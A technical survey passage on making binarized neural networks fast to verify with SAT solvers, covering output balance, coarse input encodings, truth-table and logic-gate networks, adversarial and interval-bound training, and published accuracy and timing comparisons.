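Batch normalization already produces much of this balance. It subtracts the mean of the weighted sum, so the sign function splits the distribution near its middle as long as the shift γ is close to zero. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) lists more balanced outputs as one of the benefits of batch normalization. In *Improving Accuracy of Binary Neural Networks using Unbalanced Activation Distribution*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2020) examined a small convolutional BNN and found close to equal numbers of +1 and −1 in most layers. The exceptions came after max pooling, which skews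 the distribution by keeping only the largest value in each patch.

Other methods deliberately balance neuron outputs. Qin, Gong and colleagues (2019) introduced IR-Net in *Forward and Backward Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Networks*. It uses the same entropy formula as the argument for low bounds but aims to maximize the entropy. They reason that a bit can carry the most information when both values are equally likely, and show that ordinary binarization loses information from layer to layer. Before taking the sign of the weights, IR-Net subtracts their mean, so that about half become +1 and half −1. The weighted sum then has a mean of zero, and the neuron's outputs are balanced too.

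On CIFAR10, this treatment of the weights raised the accuracy of a binarized ResNet-20 from 83.8% to 84.9%. Without the step that rescales the weights to a standard spread, accuracy was 84.3%, so balancing the weights seems to help, but only modestly.

Later work kept the idea. *Distribution-sensitive Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Network* (2021) also balances the weights to maximize information, and *Equal Bits* (2021) enforces an exact half-and-half split. *BiBERT* (2022) applies the argument to a binarized language model, and *BiDense* (2024) still treats equal shares as optimal for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image. The earlier *Regularizing Activation Distribution for Training Binarized Deep Networks* (2019) takes a milder approach. One of its penalties applies when all the values entering the sign function have the same sign, which would make the neuron's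 output constant, although a constant neuron is the best possible case for verification.

Balanced weights push the cardinality bound towards its worst value. Suppose that half of a neuron's n weights are +1 and half are −1, and that each input is on with probability q. A literal with a positive weight is true with probability q and a negated one with probability 1 − q, so the average number of true literals is

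(n/2)·q + (n/2)·(1 − q) = n/2,

whatever q is. Batch normalization places the threshold near this average, and the bound ends up close to n/2.

### How far the two aims conflict

The average number of true literals, m, equals μ + N, where N is the number of negative weights. Substituting this into the formula for the bound gives

b = m − γσ/α.

Training can therefore lower b in two ways. It can move the threshold away from the average, which makes the neuron's output less balanced. Or it can lower the average, by removing inputs or making most literals false, and leave the output balanced. For example, a neuron with 20 positive weights whose inputs are each on 15% of the time has an average of 3 true literals, so its bound can be 3 while its output is close to balanced. We can't tell from the published mean and highest bounds how CBD lowers b, so we don't know whether the lost accuracy comes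 from unbalanced neurons or just from a more restricted network.

A balanced neuron can still be easy to verify, since it can be on for half of the images and stable on every one of them. But balance makes stability less likely in practice, because the values entering the sign function are densest around their mean. A threshold at the mean therefore leaves the most images close to it, where a small perturbation can switch the neuron. If the values are normally distributed, moving the threshold up by 1.2 standard deviations halves the share of images within a short distance of it, and the neuron is then on for about 12% of images instead of 50%.

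Such a shift can improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that 1.2 was the best shift for their small convolutional network on CIFAR10, and they argue that balanced outputs are one reason BNNs are less accurate than ordinary networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shifted thresholds improved all five BNNs they tested by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. XNOR-Net, a binarized ResNet-18, gained the most, rising from 51.2% to 54.2%. On MNIST, a two-layer fully connected network gained only about 0.2 points.

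Kim and colleagues also found that training barely moves a threshold from its starting value, even though batch normalization can shift it anywhere. If the same holds for networks trained with CBD, starting with low bounds might work better than penalizing high ones later. This is a guess, because they studied accuracy and did not measure verification time.

Unbalanced outputs alone would not produce low bounds. Suppose a neuron has 400 independent literals, each equally likely to be true or false. The number of true literals then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10, so shifting the bound by 1.2 standard deviations moves it only from 200 to 212. This reduces the entropy of the output to about half a bit, but the counter is almost as large as before, and the solver still has to assign at least about 190 inputs before the output is determined. Getting the bound down to 3 or 4 requires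 far fewer inputs, or inputs whose literals are nearly always false.

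## Input levels, the output layer and the number of connections per neuron

The counting constraints described so far assume that a neuron's inputs are bits, but the first layer of an image classifier receives grey values, so its weighted sum is not a count of true literals. To write that sum exactly in clauses, a verifier would have to reproduce a processor's adder circuits and, for floating-point numbers, the rounding after every addition.

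Splitting a whole-number grey value into bits that each count 1 keeps the constraint a plain count but makes it very long. At ε = 0.3, a mid-grey pixel on the scale from 0 to 255 can take about 150 values, so each connection to it would add about 150 literals instead of one. If all pixels were like this, the number of literals and the bound would each grow about 150-fold, making the sequential counter over 20,000 times as large.

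Narodytska et al. and Jia and Rinard both avoid the problem by making the image coarser before the first weighted layer. This step is part of the deployed network, so a proof still covers every permitted change to the original grey values.

### Two ways to make the input coarser

Narodytska and colleagues turn each pixel into one bit. An extra block in front of the network applies batch normalization and the sign function to each pixel separately. If α is positive, the bit for a pixel x is 1 exactly when x ≥ μ − γσ/α. Training adjusts α and γ, so every pixel can have its own threshold.

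To build a query, the verifier evaluates this block at x − ε and x + ε. Suppose a pixel's threshold is 123 and ε is 5 grey levels. A value of 110 always gives 0 and a value of 140 always gives 1. A value of 120 can move between 115 and 125, so its bit becomes a free variable. If the solver's counterexample sets that bit to 1, the verifier gives the pixel the value 125. It can set each pixel independently because each bit depends on only one pixel.

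Jia and Rinard keep more than two levels. They divide x by a step size s, round the result to a whole number v and multiply by s again. If the perturbation lets v range from a to b, the encoding uses b − a Boolean variables:

v = a + t₁ + … + t_(b−a).

A value v from 3 to 5 can be written as v = 3 + t₁ + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are bits. Without a further constraint, 4 would have two representations, one with only t₁ true and one with only t₂ true, and the solver might search both. The clause (t₁ or not t₂) rules out the second. This is called thermometer encoding, and the true bits always come first.

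The first layer remains a set of cardinality constraints. A connection with weight +1 adds the literals t₁ and t₂ and the constant 3, while one with weight −1 adds the literals (not t₁) and (not t₂) and the constant −5. The constants move into the constraint's bound, and the factor s becomes part of the batch normalization scale.

Jia and Rinard consider it an advantage that their inputs keep more information than binarized ones. Their MNIST-MLP network, with s = 0.1, was more accurate than the one with binarized inputs (97.14% against 95.2%). But the two networks also differ in how training removes weights, whether it uses a stability penalty, and the output layer, so the gap can't be attributed to the input alone.

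The number of grey levels may matter little on MNIST. Jia and Rinard's convolutional networks use s = 0.61, which leaves at most three levels, and their undefended conv-large networks still classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

### Steps wider than the perturbation

The choice of s = 0.61 also has a large effect on verification. Under the rounding rule, the boundaries between neighbouring levels are s apart, and a perturbed pixel can move within an interval of length 2ε. If s is greater than 2ε, the interval contains at most one boundary, so the pixel can reach at most two levels and needs at most one Boolean variable, as with binarized inputs.

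Jia and Rinard chose steps just above this limit. They used 0.61 on MNIST, where their largest ε is 0.3, and 0.064 (about 16.3/255) on CIFAR10, where it is 8/255. They reason that a robust network should ignore changes of up to ε, so rounding at this scale should not discard useful information. They also report that trying a few different steps made no noticeable difference to test accuracy.

Many pixels need no variables. The table lists the MNIST grey values, on a scale of 0 to 255, that can change level when s = 0.61. The notation in their paper suggests rounding to the nearest level but is slightly ambiguous, so the table also covers rounding down.

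| Rounding | Levels | Boundaries | Can change at ε = 0.1 | Can change at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the nearest level | 3 | 0.305 and 0.915 | 53–103 and 208–255 | all except 0, 1, 155 and 156 |
| down | 2 | 0.61 | 131–181 | 80–232 |

A black pixel can't change level under either rule, because even at ε = 0.3 it rises only to 0.3, which is below the first boundary. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are completely black, so only around 150 of the 784 can affect the network. If the network rounds down, white pixels are fixed too, and an attacker can change only the grey edges of the strokes.

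Robustness to noise in the digit's background therefore comes entirely from the input layer. Any network with the same input layer would have it, even one trained without adversarial examples. The input layer also shortens the formula, since a dense first-layer neuron has about 150 undecided literals instead of 784.

Rounding can also make an attack stronger. When a pixel crosses a boundary, its rounded value changes by the full step of 0.61, although the attacker moved the pixel by at most 0.3. Rounding is probably still worthwhile on MNIST, because so many pixels are far from a boundary. On CIFAR10, grey values are spread much more widely. At ε = 8/255, about 98% of the possible values are close enough to a boundary to cross it, so the input layer keeps almost no pixel values constant and roughly doubles the size of each change. At ε = 2/255, about a quarter of the values can cross, and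 the change is then eight times ε.

Coarse inputs alone do not make a network fast to verify or robust. The ternary and BinMask versions of the undefended conv-small network for MNIST both use an input step of s = 0.61, yet only the BinMask version was fast to verify and robust on about half of the images. Conv-large uses the same step, and most of its MNIST queries timed out when it was trained without cardinality bound decay.

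Jia and Rinard don't report verification times for the same network trained with different step sizes s, so we don't know how much the coarse inputs contribute when combined with the other changes. Training conv-small with s = 0.1 and s = 0.61 and verifying both at ε = 0.3 would measure this directly.

### Zero padding and the output layer

EEV simplifies the formula by writing hidden bits as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. When a convolutional filter reaches over the edge of the image, the network fills the missing positions with zeros. Because EEV's bits are 0 and 1, this padding is the constant "false", and the constraint is the same at every position, with some literals already fixed at the edge. If the bits were −1 and +1, a zero would be neither value, and a neuron at the edge would need a different bound from one in the middle because it has fewer real inputs. Both conv-small and conv-large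 pad their images. The networks of Narodytska and colleagues are fully connected and need no padding.

The second choice concerns batch normalization in the last layer, where every class has a real-valued score. Ordinary batch normalization gives each class its own scale, so the constraint that compares two classes weighs its literals by different amounts and is no longer a count. If the scales are 0.3 for class A and 0.2 for class B, a bit with weight +1 in both scores has a coefficient of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in the comparison, while a bit with weight +1 for A and −1 for B has a coefficient of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

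Jia and Rinard use a single variance and a single scale γ for the whole output layer so that the verifier can divide by the scale when it compares two classes. The remaining coefficients are whole numbers from −2 to 2, which the verifier can handle by duplicating variables, as in any sparse output layer.

They tested this restriction on the undefended conv-small network for CIFAR10. Accuracy was 55.22% with a common scale for all classes, 54.74% with a separate scale for each class, and 52.04% without any normalization in the last layer. Each figure comes from one training run, so the half-point gain may be chance, but the restriction does not seem to reduce accuracy. Narodytska and colleagues do not use batch normalization in their output layer, which may explain part of the accuracy gap on MNIST-MLP.

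### Neurons as truth tables

With penalties on weights and bounds, the fan-in of each neuron is known only after training. Another approach limits fan-in before training, so that every neuron depends on only a few bits. A program can then try all combinations of those bits and write the neuron as a truth table, without any counting.

Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022), in *Truth-Table Net*, illustrate this with a 2 × 2 filter that has real-valued weights. Its output y is 1 when

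10x₀ − x₁ + 3x₂ − 5x₃ > 0.

There are 16 possible inputs. If x₀ = 1, the sum is always positive, because the other terms can subtract at most 6. If x₀ = 0, it is positive only when x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The table therefore reduces to

y = x₀ or (x₂ and not x₃).

The input x₁ has disappeared because it never changes the result. Four clauses express the whole neuron, with no auxiliary variables:

(not y or x₀ or x₂), (not y or x₀ or not x₃), (y or not x₀), (y or not x₂ or x₃).

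A sequential counter could not encode this neuron directly, because the neuron's weights have different sizes. A truth table depends only on which inputs produce a 1, so the calculation that produces the output can be arbitrarily complicated. Benamira and colleagues use two convolutions with real-valued weights and a nonlinear function between them. Such a filter can compute whether exactly one of two bits is true, which no single binarized neuron can do.

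Keeping the number of inputs small is difficult. A 2 × 2 filter over 32 channels has 128 inputs, so its table would have 2¹²⁸ rows. Dividing the channels into groups and applying each filter to only one group reduces this number. With 16 groups, each filter covers two channels and has eight inputs, so its table has 256 rows.

*Truth Table Net*, a longer 2024 paper by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, sets the limit at 16 inputs. A standard computer can fill in the 65,536 rows of a 16-input truth table in less than a millisecond. For up to 12 inputs, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of simplifying logical formulas, then finds the smallest equivalent formula. For 13 to 16 inputs, a related program finds a compact one.

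### How truth-table networks compare with EEV

For verification, Benamira and colleagues used filters with nine inputs, one-bit weights in the final layer, and the same input processing and training set-up as Jia and Rinard. In the 2022 version, this processing makes the input coarser by rounding the pixels to steps and then applying a learned threshold. The solver was MiniCard, which handles cardinality constraints directly.

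Benamira and colleagues compare their results only with conv-large and conclude that their networks are faster to verify in every setting. The table also includes conv-small. Each cell lists the truth-table network first, then EEV's conv-small and conv-large. The times include the time spent building the formula.

| Dataset | ε | Natural accuracy (%) | Verifiable accuracy (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
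| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.33 / 97.44 / 97.46 | 95.12 / 89.29 / 91.68 | 0.012 / 0.016 / 0.112 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.43 / 94.31 / 96.36 | 66.24 / 66.42 / 77.59 | 0.065 / 0.015 / 0.118 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 49.23 / 46.58 / 47.35 | 32.32 / 26.13 / 30.49 | 0.060 / 0.027 / 0.175 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 31.13 / 37.75 / 35.00 | 21.08 / 18.93 / 22.55 | 0.040 / 0.033 / 0.178 |

Conv-small is faster than the truth-table network in three of the four settings, but the experiments ran on different computers, so differences of this size mean little. Accuracy is a better reason to prefer truth tables, at least for small perturbations. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the truth-table network's verifiable accuracy is 3.4 points higher than conv-large's. At ε = 0.3 it is 11 points lower, and Benamira and colleagues list weakness against large perturbations as a limitation of their method.

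The MNIST figures need some caution because the 2024 paper reports lower verifiable accuracies than the 2022 version, and its main text doesn't explain why. The 2022 figures, 97.12% and 86.24%, would beat EEV at both perturbation sizes.

Truth-table networks depend much less on a special solver. Benamira and colleagues tried nine solvers on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and average solving times ranged only from 0.0008 seconds with MiniCard to 0.0033 seconds with the slowest. Building the formula must therefore take nearly all of the 0.065 seconds in the table. They contrast these solving times with the 0.242 seconds that MiniSat, an ordinary SAT solver, took on the conv-large BNN. On conv-small, MiniSat took 0.060 seconds.

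Benamira and colleagues also report that their method is more than 1,000 times faster than α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier for real-valued networks. On MNIST, their method averaged 0.06 seconds and α-β-CROWN averaged 96 seconds. But α-β-CROWN was checking different networks, and they say the two approaches can't be compared directly.

### Networks of two-input gates

Each neuron in a logic-gate network receives only two bits and computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND or XOR. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train these networks by gradient descent. The connections are random and never change, so training only chooses each neuron's function.

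To make this choice gradually, the training program replaces each function with a smooth version for inputs between 0 and 1. AND becomes the product ab, for example, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 results, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, the program keeps only the function with the largest weight. The result is an ordinary logical circuit. An AND gate takes three clauses,

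(not y or a), (not y or b), (y or not a or not b),

and an XOR gate takes four.

The output layer also requires counting, because a logic gate network divides its final gates into one block per class and predicts the class whose block contains the most true bits. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) encode this step with sorting networks, circuits that move all true bits in a block to the front. One block has a higher score than another if its sorted list has a true bit in a position where the other list has a false one.

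Kresse and colleagues looked for any two similar inputs that the network classifies differently despite high confidence on the first, rather than checking robustness around individual images. They measured confidence as the winning class's share of all true output bits. The formula contains two copies of the network, and both inputs are variables that the solver, Kissat, can set. In the fairness version, the two inputs describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. For each network, the researchers searched for the lowest confidence above which no such pair exists.

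Thermometer encoding makes it easy to require that two unknown numbers differ by at most ε steps. If bit k of either number is true, bit k − ε of the other must also be true. Each of these requirements is a clause with two literals.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and the data were tables about people, such as census and credit records. On four of the five datasets, Kissat finished the fairness queries about gender and ethnicity within the eight-hour limit for all networks. On the fifth, German Credit, it timed out for nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. So even a network of a few hundred tiny gates can be hard to verify when the query leaves most input values unspecified.

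On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person's income is high or low, Kresse and colleagues also varied the size of the output layer separately. Enlarging the earlier layers while keeping 150 output gates increased the solving time only slightly, but adding output gates increased it substantially. Adding output gates also improved accuracy more, to 83.4% with 300 gates, compared with 82.6% for the largest network with 150. More output bits make the counts longer and also allow finer differences in confidence, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

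These times can't be compared with EEV's, because the data and the queries are different. A limited search found no verification results for logic-gate networks on images. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) extends the image networks by replacing each convolutional filter with a binary tree of gates, so a tree of depth 3 reads eight bits and contains seven gates. The search found only one successor from 2026, *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, which is about making networks of such trees larger.

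### Fixing fan-in in advance or learning it

A fixed limit on the number of connections per neuron guarantees that no neuron will be unusually hard to encode, whereas penalties only make this likely. In the undefended ternary conv-large network, for example, cardinality bound decay left at least one neuron with a very high bound, and verification remained slow. With at most nine inputs per filter, such outliers can't occur, and there is no penalty to tune. The guarantee does not cover the final layer, which still requires counting.

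The main disadvantage is that the designer must choose how many inputs each neuron gets, and usually which ones, before knowing which are useful. In the undefended BinMask version of conv-small for MNIST, a limit of 16 would have been unnecessary in the first layer, where filters kept 1.4 inputs on average, and too strict in the second, where they kept 26.

A lower limit also reduces accuracy on harder images. Benamira and colleagues measured this on CIFAR10 without adversarial training:

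| Inputs per filter | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 77.5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

These networks begin with a convolutional layer that has floating-point weights, so they would be much harder to write as a formula than the networks used for verification. Without that layer, accuracy was 50.10% with six inputs per filter and 70.75% with 12. The number of gates needed to write out the network rose more than 300-fold, from 565,000 to 189 million.

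Low fan-in doesn't guarantee a small formula. A truth table doubles in size with every additional input, whereas a counting constraint encoded as a sequential counter grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. Truth tables therefore work better for very small neurons, and counting constraints for neurons with dozens of inputs. Two-input gates avoid large tables, but a network then needs many gates to combine information from distant parts of an image. The largest logic-gate network in the 2024 comparison used 5.12 million gates and reached 62.14% accuracy on CIFAR10.

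The published comparisons change the type of neuron, the wiring and the training at once, so they don't show whether fixing fan-in is better than learning it. A more direct test would be to train a BNN with BinMask and a hard limit on the number of connections per neuron. The limit would rule out neurons with unusually many connections, while training would still determine which inputs to keep.

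## Adversarial training for robustness that the solver can confirm

The methods described so far make a network fast to verify, but they don't make it robust. MiniSatCS needed only three milliseconds per image for the undefended BinMask version of conv-small on CIFAR10. But at ε = 2/255, it proved none of the 40 test images robust on this or any other undefended CIFAR10 network that Jia and Rinard tested. With only 40 images, the true share of robust images could be as high as about 7%. Some undefended MNIST networks did better, partly because of their coarse input layer, and conv-large with BinMask and cardinality bound decay reached 70%.

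When Jia and Rinard trained conv-small on perturbed CIFAR10 images with ε = 2/255, its verifiable accuracy reached 26.13% on the full test set. Natural accuracy fell from 55.22% to 46.58%.

### Training against an attack

Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst error within each image's box:

minimize, over the weights, the average of max L(F(x′), c) over all x′ within ε of x,

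where L is the training error and c the correct class. Finding the true maximum is as hard as exact verification, so the training program uses PGD to look for a bad x′ and trains on whatever it finds. Each PGD step moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of g, the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularized this training method for real-valued networks in 2018.

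Jia and Rinard made the attack stronger as training went on. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and increased ε linearly from zero to its final value over the first 100. They also raised the number of PGD steps from 0 to 10 over the first 50 epochs.

The image that PGD finds gives only a lower bound on the worst error. If the attack is weak, the network trains on nearly harmless perturbations, and its PGD accuracy looks misleadingly good when researchers test it with the same attack.

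### Why gradient attacks struggle with BNNs

The gradient g must pass backwards through every sign function between the scores and the pixels, so the attack needs a substitute gradient, just as training does. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, suspected that two properties of BNNs hide useful gradients. One is that their scores are unusually large, about four times a full-precision network's in one of their tests, which can make the error almost flat. The other, which they considered harder to overcome, is that the gradients are inherently discontinuous. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, also argue that the discrete structure weakens gradient-based attacks.

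*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) tested for this problem in larger BNNs. Running PGD for more steps did not strengthen the attack. Black-box attacks, which don't use the target network's gradients, succeeded more often than PGD, which uses them. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the gradients must have been misleading. The paper calls the result "fake robustness", although a third check, enlarging the box, showed nothing wrong.

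With an exact verifier, we can measure how much PGD accuracy overstates robustness. Jia and Rinard trained conv-large on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and tested it at ε = 0.3. PGD accuracy was 86.98%, but verifiable accuracy was only 40.14%. Almost no queries timed out, so more than half of the images that survived PGD had an adversarial perturbation that PGD missed.

### Three substitute gradients

Suppose that r is the value entering a sign function and g_q is the gradient with respect to the function's output. Jia and Rinard compare three rules for the gradient g_r with respect to r:

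- hard tanh: g_r = g_q if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise;
- tanh: g_r = (1 − tanh² r) · g_q;
- adaptive gradient cancelling: g_r = (1 − tanh²(αr)) · g_q.

The network still computes the sign on the forward pass, so the rules change only the gradients used for training and for the attack. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies g_q.

| r | Hard tanh | Tanh | Adaptive, α = 0.6 | Adaptive, α = 3.0 |
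|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00002 |

Hard tanh is the usual choice for training BNNs, but it discards a lot of information. If r follows a standard normal distribution, 32% of neurons lie outside the range from −1 to 1 and pass no gradient back. Conv-large has six hidden layers, so if the neurons were independent, only about one path in ten between a pixel and a score would carry any gradient. Hard tanh also gives a neuron at 0.95 the same weight as one at 0.05, although the second is much easier to flip. The tanh rule gives more weight to neurons near zero and still passes some gradient through the others. On one conv-small network, switching from hard tanh to tanh raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

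Adaptive gradient cancelling adjusts the width of the curve through a parameter α. Jia and Rinard assume that a stronger attack indicates better gradients, so they choose the α with which PGD succeeds most often. They try seven values, from 0.6 to 3.0 in steps of 0.4, and use the same α for every neuron. One of these values, 1.0, gives the ordinary tanh rule.

The paper's main text and appendix differ slightly on when the program chooses α. According to the main text, it does so at the beginning of each epoch. According to the appendix, it measures attack success on 40 minibatches "sampled at the first epoch" (5,120 training images). Both can be true if the program draws these images once and reuses them in every epoch, but the appendix could also mean that the program chooses α only once.

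### Adding the solver's counterexamples

PGD misses some adversarial images even with the best substitute gradient. For conv-large, Jia and Rinard therefore used MiniSatCS in the last ten epochs to generate adversarial examples for training images on which PGD had failed.

This is practical only because the network is already easy to verify. On CIFAR10, building and solving a query for the finished conv-large network took 0.178 seconds on average, and PGD failed on about a quarter of the test images that had to be classified. If the 50,000 training images give similar results, an epoch needs about 13,000 queries, which would take roughly 40 minutes to run one after another. For a network whose queries often reach a one-hour limit, an epoch would take about a year.

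The table compares conv-large networks trained and tested on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Verifiable accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 11.13 | 22.79 | 35.42 |
| Tanh | 14.70 | 24.98 | 38.79 |
| Adaptive | 20.08 | 24.69 | 35.17 |
| Adaptive + solver | 22.55 | 26.41 | 35.00 |

Verifiable accuracy doubles from the first row to the last, while PGD accuracy rises by less than four points. PGD accuracy also ranks two of the networks in the wrong order. It is slightly higher with tanh than with the adaptive rule, but verifiable accuracy is more than five points higher with the adaptive rule. Each network was attacked with the gradient rule used to train it, so the PGD figures don't come from the same attack, whereas verifiable accuracy measures the same thing for every network.

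However, the adaptive rule lowers natural accuracy by 3.6 points compared with tanh. Each result also comes from a single training run, which matters most for the 2.5-point gain from the solver's counterexamples. The MNIST results suggest that this gain is real. At ε = 0.3, Jia and Rinard list two conv-large networks with verifiable accuracies of 72.48% and 77.59%. The second appears to differ only in having been trained with counterexamples. The two networks' PGD accuracies are almost identical, at 87.82% and 87.90%.

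The experiment doesn't show why the adaptive rule works, because it changes both the attack and the gradients that update the weights. A comparison that used one rule for the attack and another for the weight updates would separate the two effects.

In his thesis *Towards Reliable AI via Efficient Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia (2021) calls this the first technique for training robust BNNs. His claim that earlier methods "do not produce robust BNNs" is a little too strong, because training with hard tanh gave a verifiable accuracy of 11.13%, whereas the undefended conv-large networks had 0% on the 40 images tested.

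### Training with larger perturbations

Robust training also affects verification speed, although one NeurIPS reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper thought the section on it was out of place in a paper about efficient verification. Jia and Rinard trained networks with a small and a large ε and verified each network at three values of ε, with a limit of 120 seconds per query. In the last three columns, the test values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR10. The times exclude building the formula.

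| Network | Training ε | Zero weights (%) | Mean solving time (ms) | PGD accuracy (%) | Verifiable accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST | 0.1 | 90 | 0.4 / 2.1 / 71.3 | 93.47 / 86.22 / 70.68 | 89.29 / 66.49 / 25.45 |
| conv-small, MNIST | 0.3 | 94 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 91.74 / 87.43 / 80.70 | 90.24 / 82.14 / 66.42 |
| conv-large, MNIST | 0.1 | 91 | 2.5 / 12.9 / 126.9 | 95.47 / 92.56 / 86.98 | 91.68 / 75.35 / 40.14 |
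| conv-large, MNIST | 0.3 | 87 | 1.0 / 1.8 / 3.9 | 94.82 / 92.19 / 87.90 | 93.71 / 88.55 / 77.59 |
| conv-small, CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 94 | 1.3 / 1.7 / 2.5 | 33.70 / 18.85 / 9.32 | 26.13 / 8.26 / 2.39 |
| conv-small, CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 96 | 0.9 / 1.1 / 1.4 | 33.88 / 29.02 / 24.60 | 32.18 / 24.82 / 18.93 |
| conv-large, CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 85 | 9.7 / 13.6 / 14.1 | 38.22 / 28.20 / 19.60 | 30.49 / 13.30 / 4.98 |
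| conv-large, CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 98 | 8.7 / 8.4 / 9.0 | 32.45 / 29.17 / 26.41 | 31.20 / 26.39 / 22.55 |

For the same test ε, training with the larger ε makes solving faster in every case except conv-small on MNIST at 0.1, where the times are equal. The effect is largest on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where solving is about 120 times faster for conv-small and 33 times faster for conv-large. On CIFAR10, the speedup is less than twofold. Building the formula usually takes longer than solving it, so the speedups in total time are smaller. The two for MNIST at ε = 0.3 fall to six times and two times.

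Jia and Rinard offer two explanations. Robust networks react less to changes in the input, which may let the solver learn simpler clauses, and stronger adversarial training usually leaves fewer non-zero weights. They did not isolate either effect. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since conv-large on MNIST became denser with the larger ε and was still much faster to verify. To test the first explanation, one could fix the connections, train the network with different values of ε and count the clauses and stable neurons.

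The larger training ε also improved verifiable accuracy at the smallest test ε for all four pairs, though PGD accuracy fell in three of them. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, for example, conv-large gained two points of verifiable accuracy but lost 0.65 points of PGD accuracy, so choosing between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have meant picking the less robust one.

### Training on interval bounds

Certified training avoids the weak-attack problem by not using an attack. Xu and Singh (2025) explain in *Compression Aware Certified Training* that it overestimates the worst error within the box, whereas adversarial training underestimates it. The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP). Like the stability penalty, IBP computes interval bounds for every neuron, but it trains the network on the worst scores that these bounds allow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*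 (2026) describes IBP as central to all recent leading methods for certified training.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted IBP to networks that calculate with small whole numbers, typically of 8 bits. If input j has a range with midpoint mⱼ and half-width dⱼ, the weighted sum has

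midpoint = Σ wⱼmⱼ + bias and half-width = Σ |wⱼ|dⱼ.

The earlier neuron has weights (−1, −1, 1), with its first two inputs fixed at −1 and the third free. The midpoint is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the half-width is 1, so the sum lies between 1 and 3, as before. The program then scales, rounds and clips both ends of the range exactly as the network would. These operations never reverse the order of two numbers, so the bounds remain valid.

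The training error compares the bounds on the final scores. For every wrong class i whose upper bound reaches the lower bound of the correct class c, it adds

ub(yᵢ) − lb(y_c).

Suppose the correct class scores at least 3, while two wrong classes score at most 2.5 and 4. The first wrong class adds nothing to the loss, and the second adds 1. Once every wrong class's upper bound is below 3, the network is provably robust at that image.

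Bounding the scores separately can lose information about how they vary together. If A's score is v and B's is v − 1, with v either 0 or 1, A always wins by 1, but the separate ranges, 0 to 1 for A and −1 to 0 for B, allow a tie at 0. IBP can instead bound the difference between the scores, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes. Lechner and colleagues also do this.

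Their method still needs a substitute gradient for rounding. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) calls such substitutes the backbone of training for quantized networks. A poor substitute does much less harm here than in PGD training. It can still make the network train badly, but it can't make a vulnerable network look robust, because the bounds come from the forward pass and are valid whatever the gradient is.

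### Results for quantized networks and the obstacle for BNNs

Lechner and colleagues verified their networks by computing interval bounds, running PGD if the bounds were inconclusive, and splitting the input box in two if PGD found no counterexample. The splitting eventually ends because the inputs are whole numbers, but they stopped after 20 seconds per image. At ε = 4, about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, certified accuracy was 95.6% on MNIST and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with previous bests of 53% and 36%. Most of the gain came from training, since splitting reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

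CIFAR10 was much harder. With strong weight decay, natural accuracy was 30.0% and certified accuracy at ε = 4 was 22.4%. With weak decay, natural accuracy rose to 83.1% but certified accuracy fell to 0%. Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clipping, which happens when the ends of many ranges hit the smallest or largest number the format can hold, where the gradient is zero.

Xu and Singh later obtained better CIFAR10 results with the same method and a seven-layer convolutional network. Their 8-bit version reached a certified accuracy of 56.90% at ε = 2/255 and 20.75% at 8/255. Jia and Rinard's best BNNs trained for the same perturbations reached 30.49% and 22.55%, so the extra bits and certified training helped much only at the smaller ε. This comparison is rough because the networks have different architectures.

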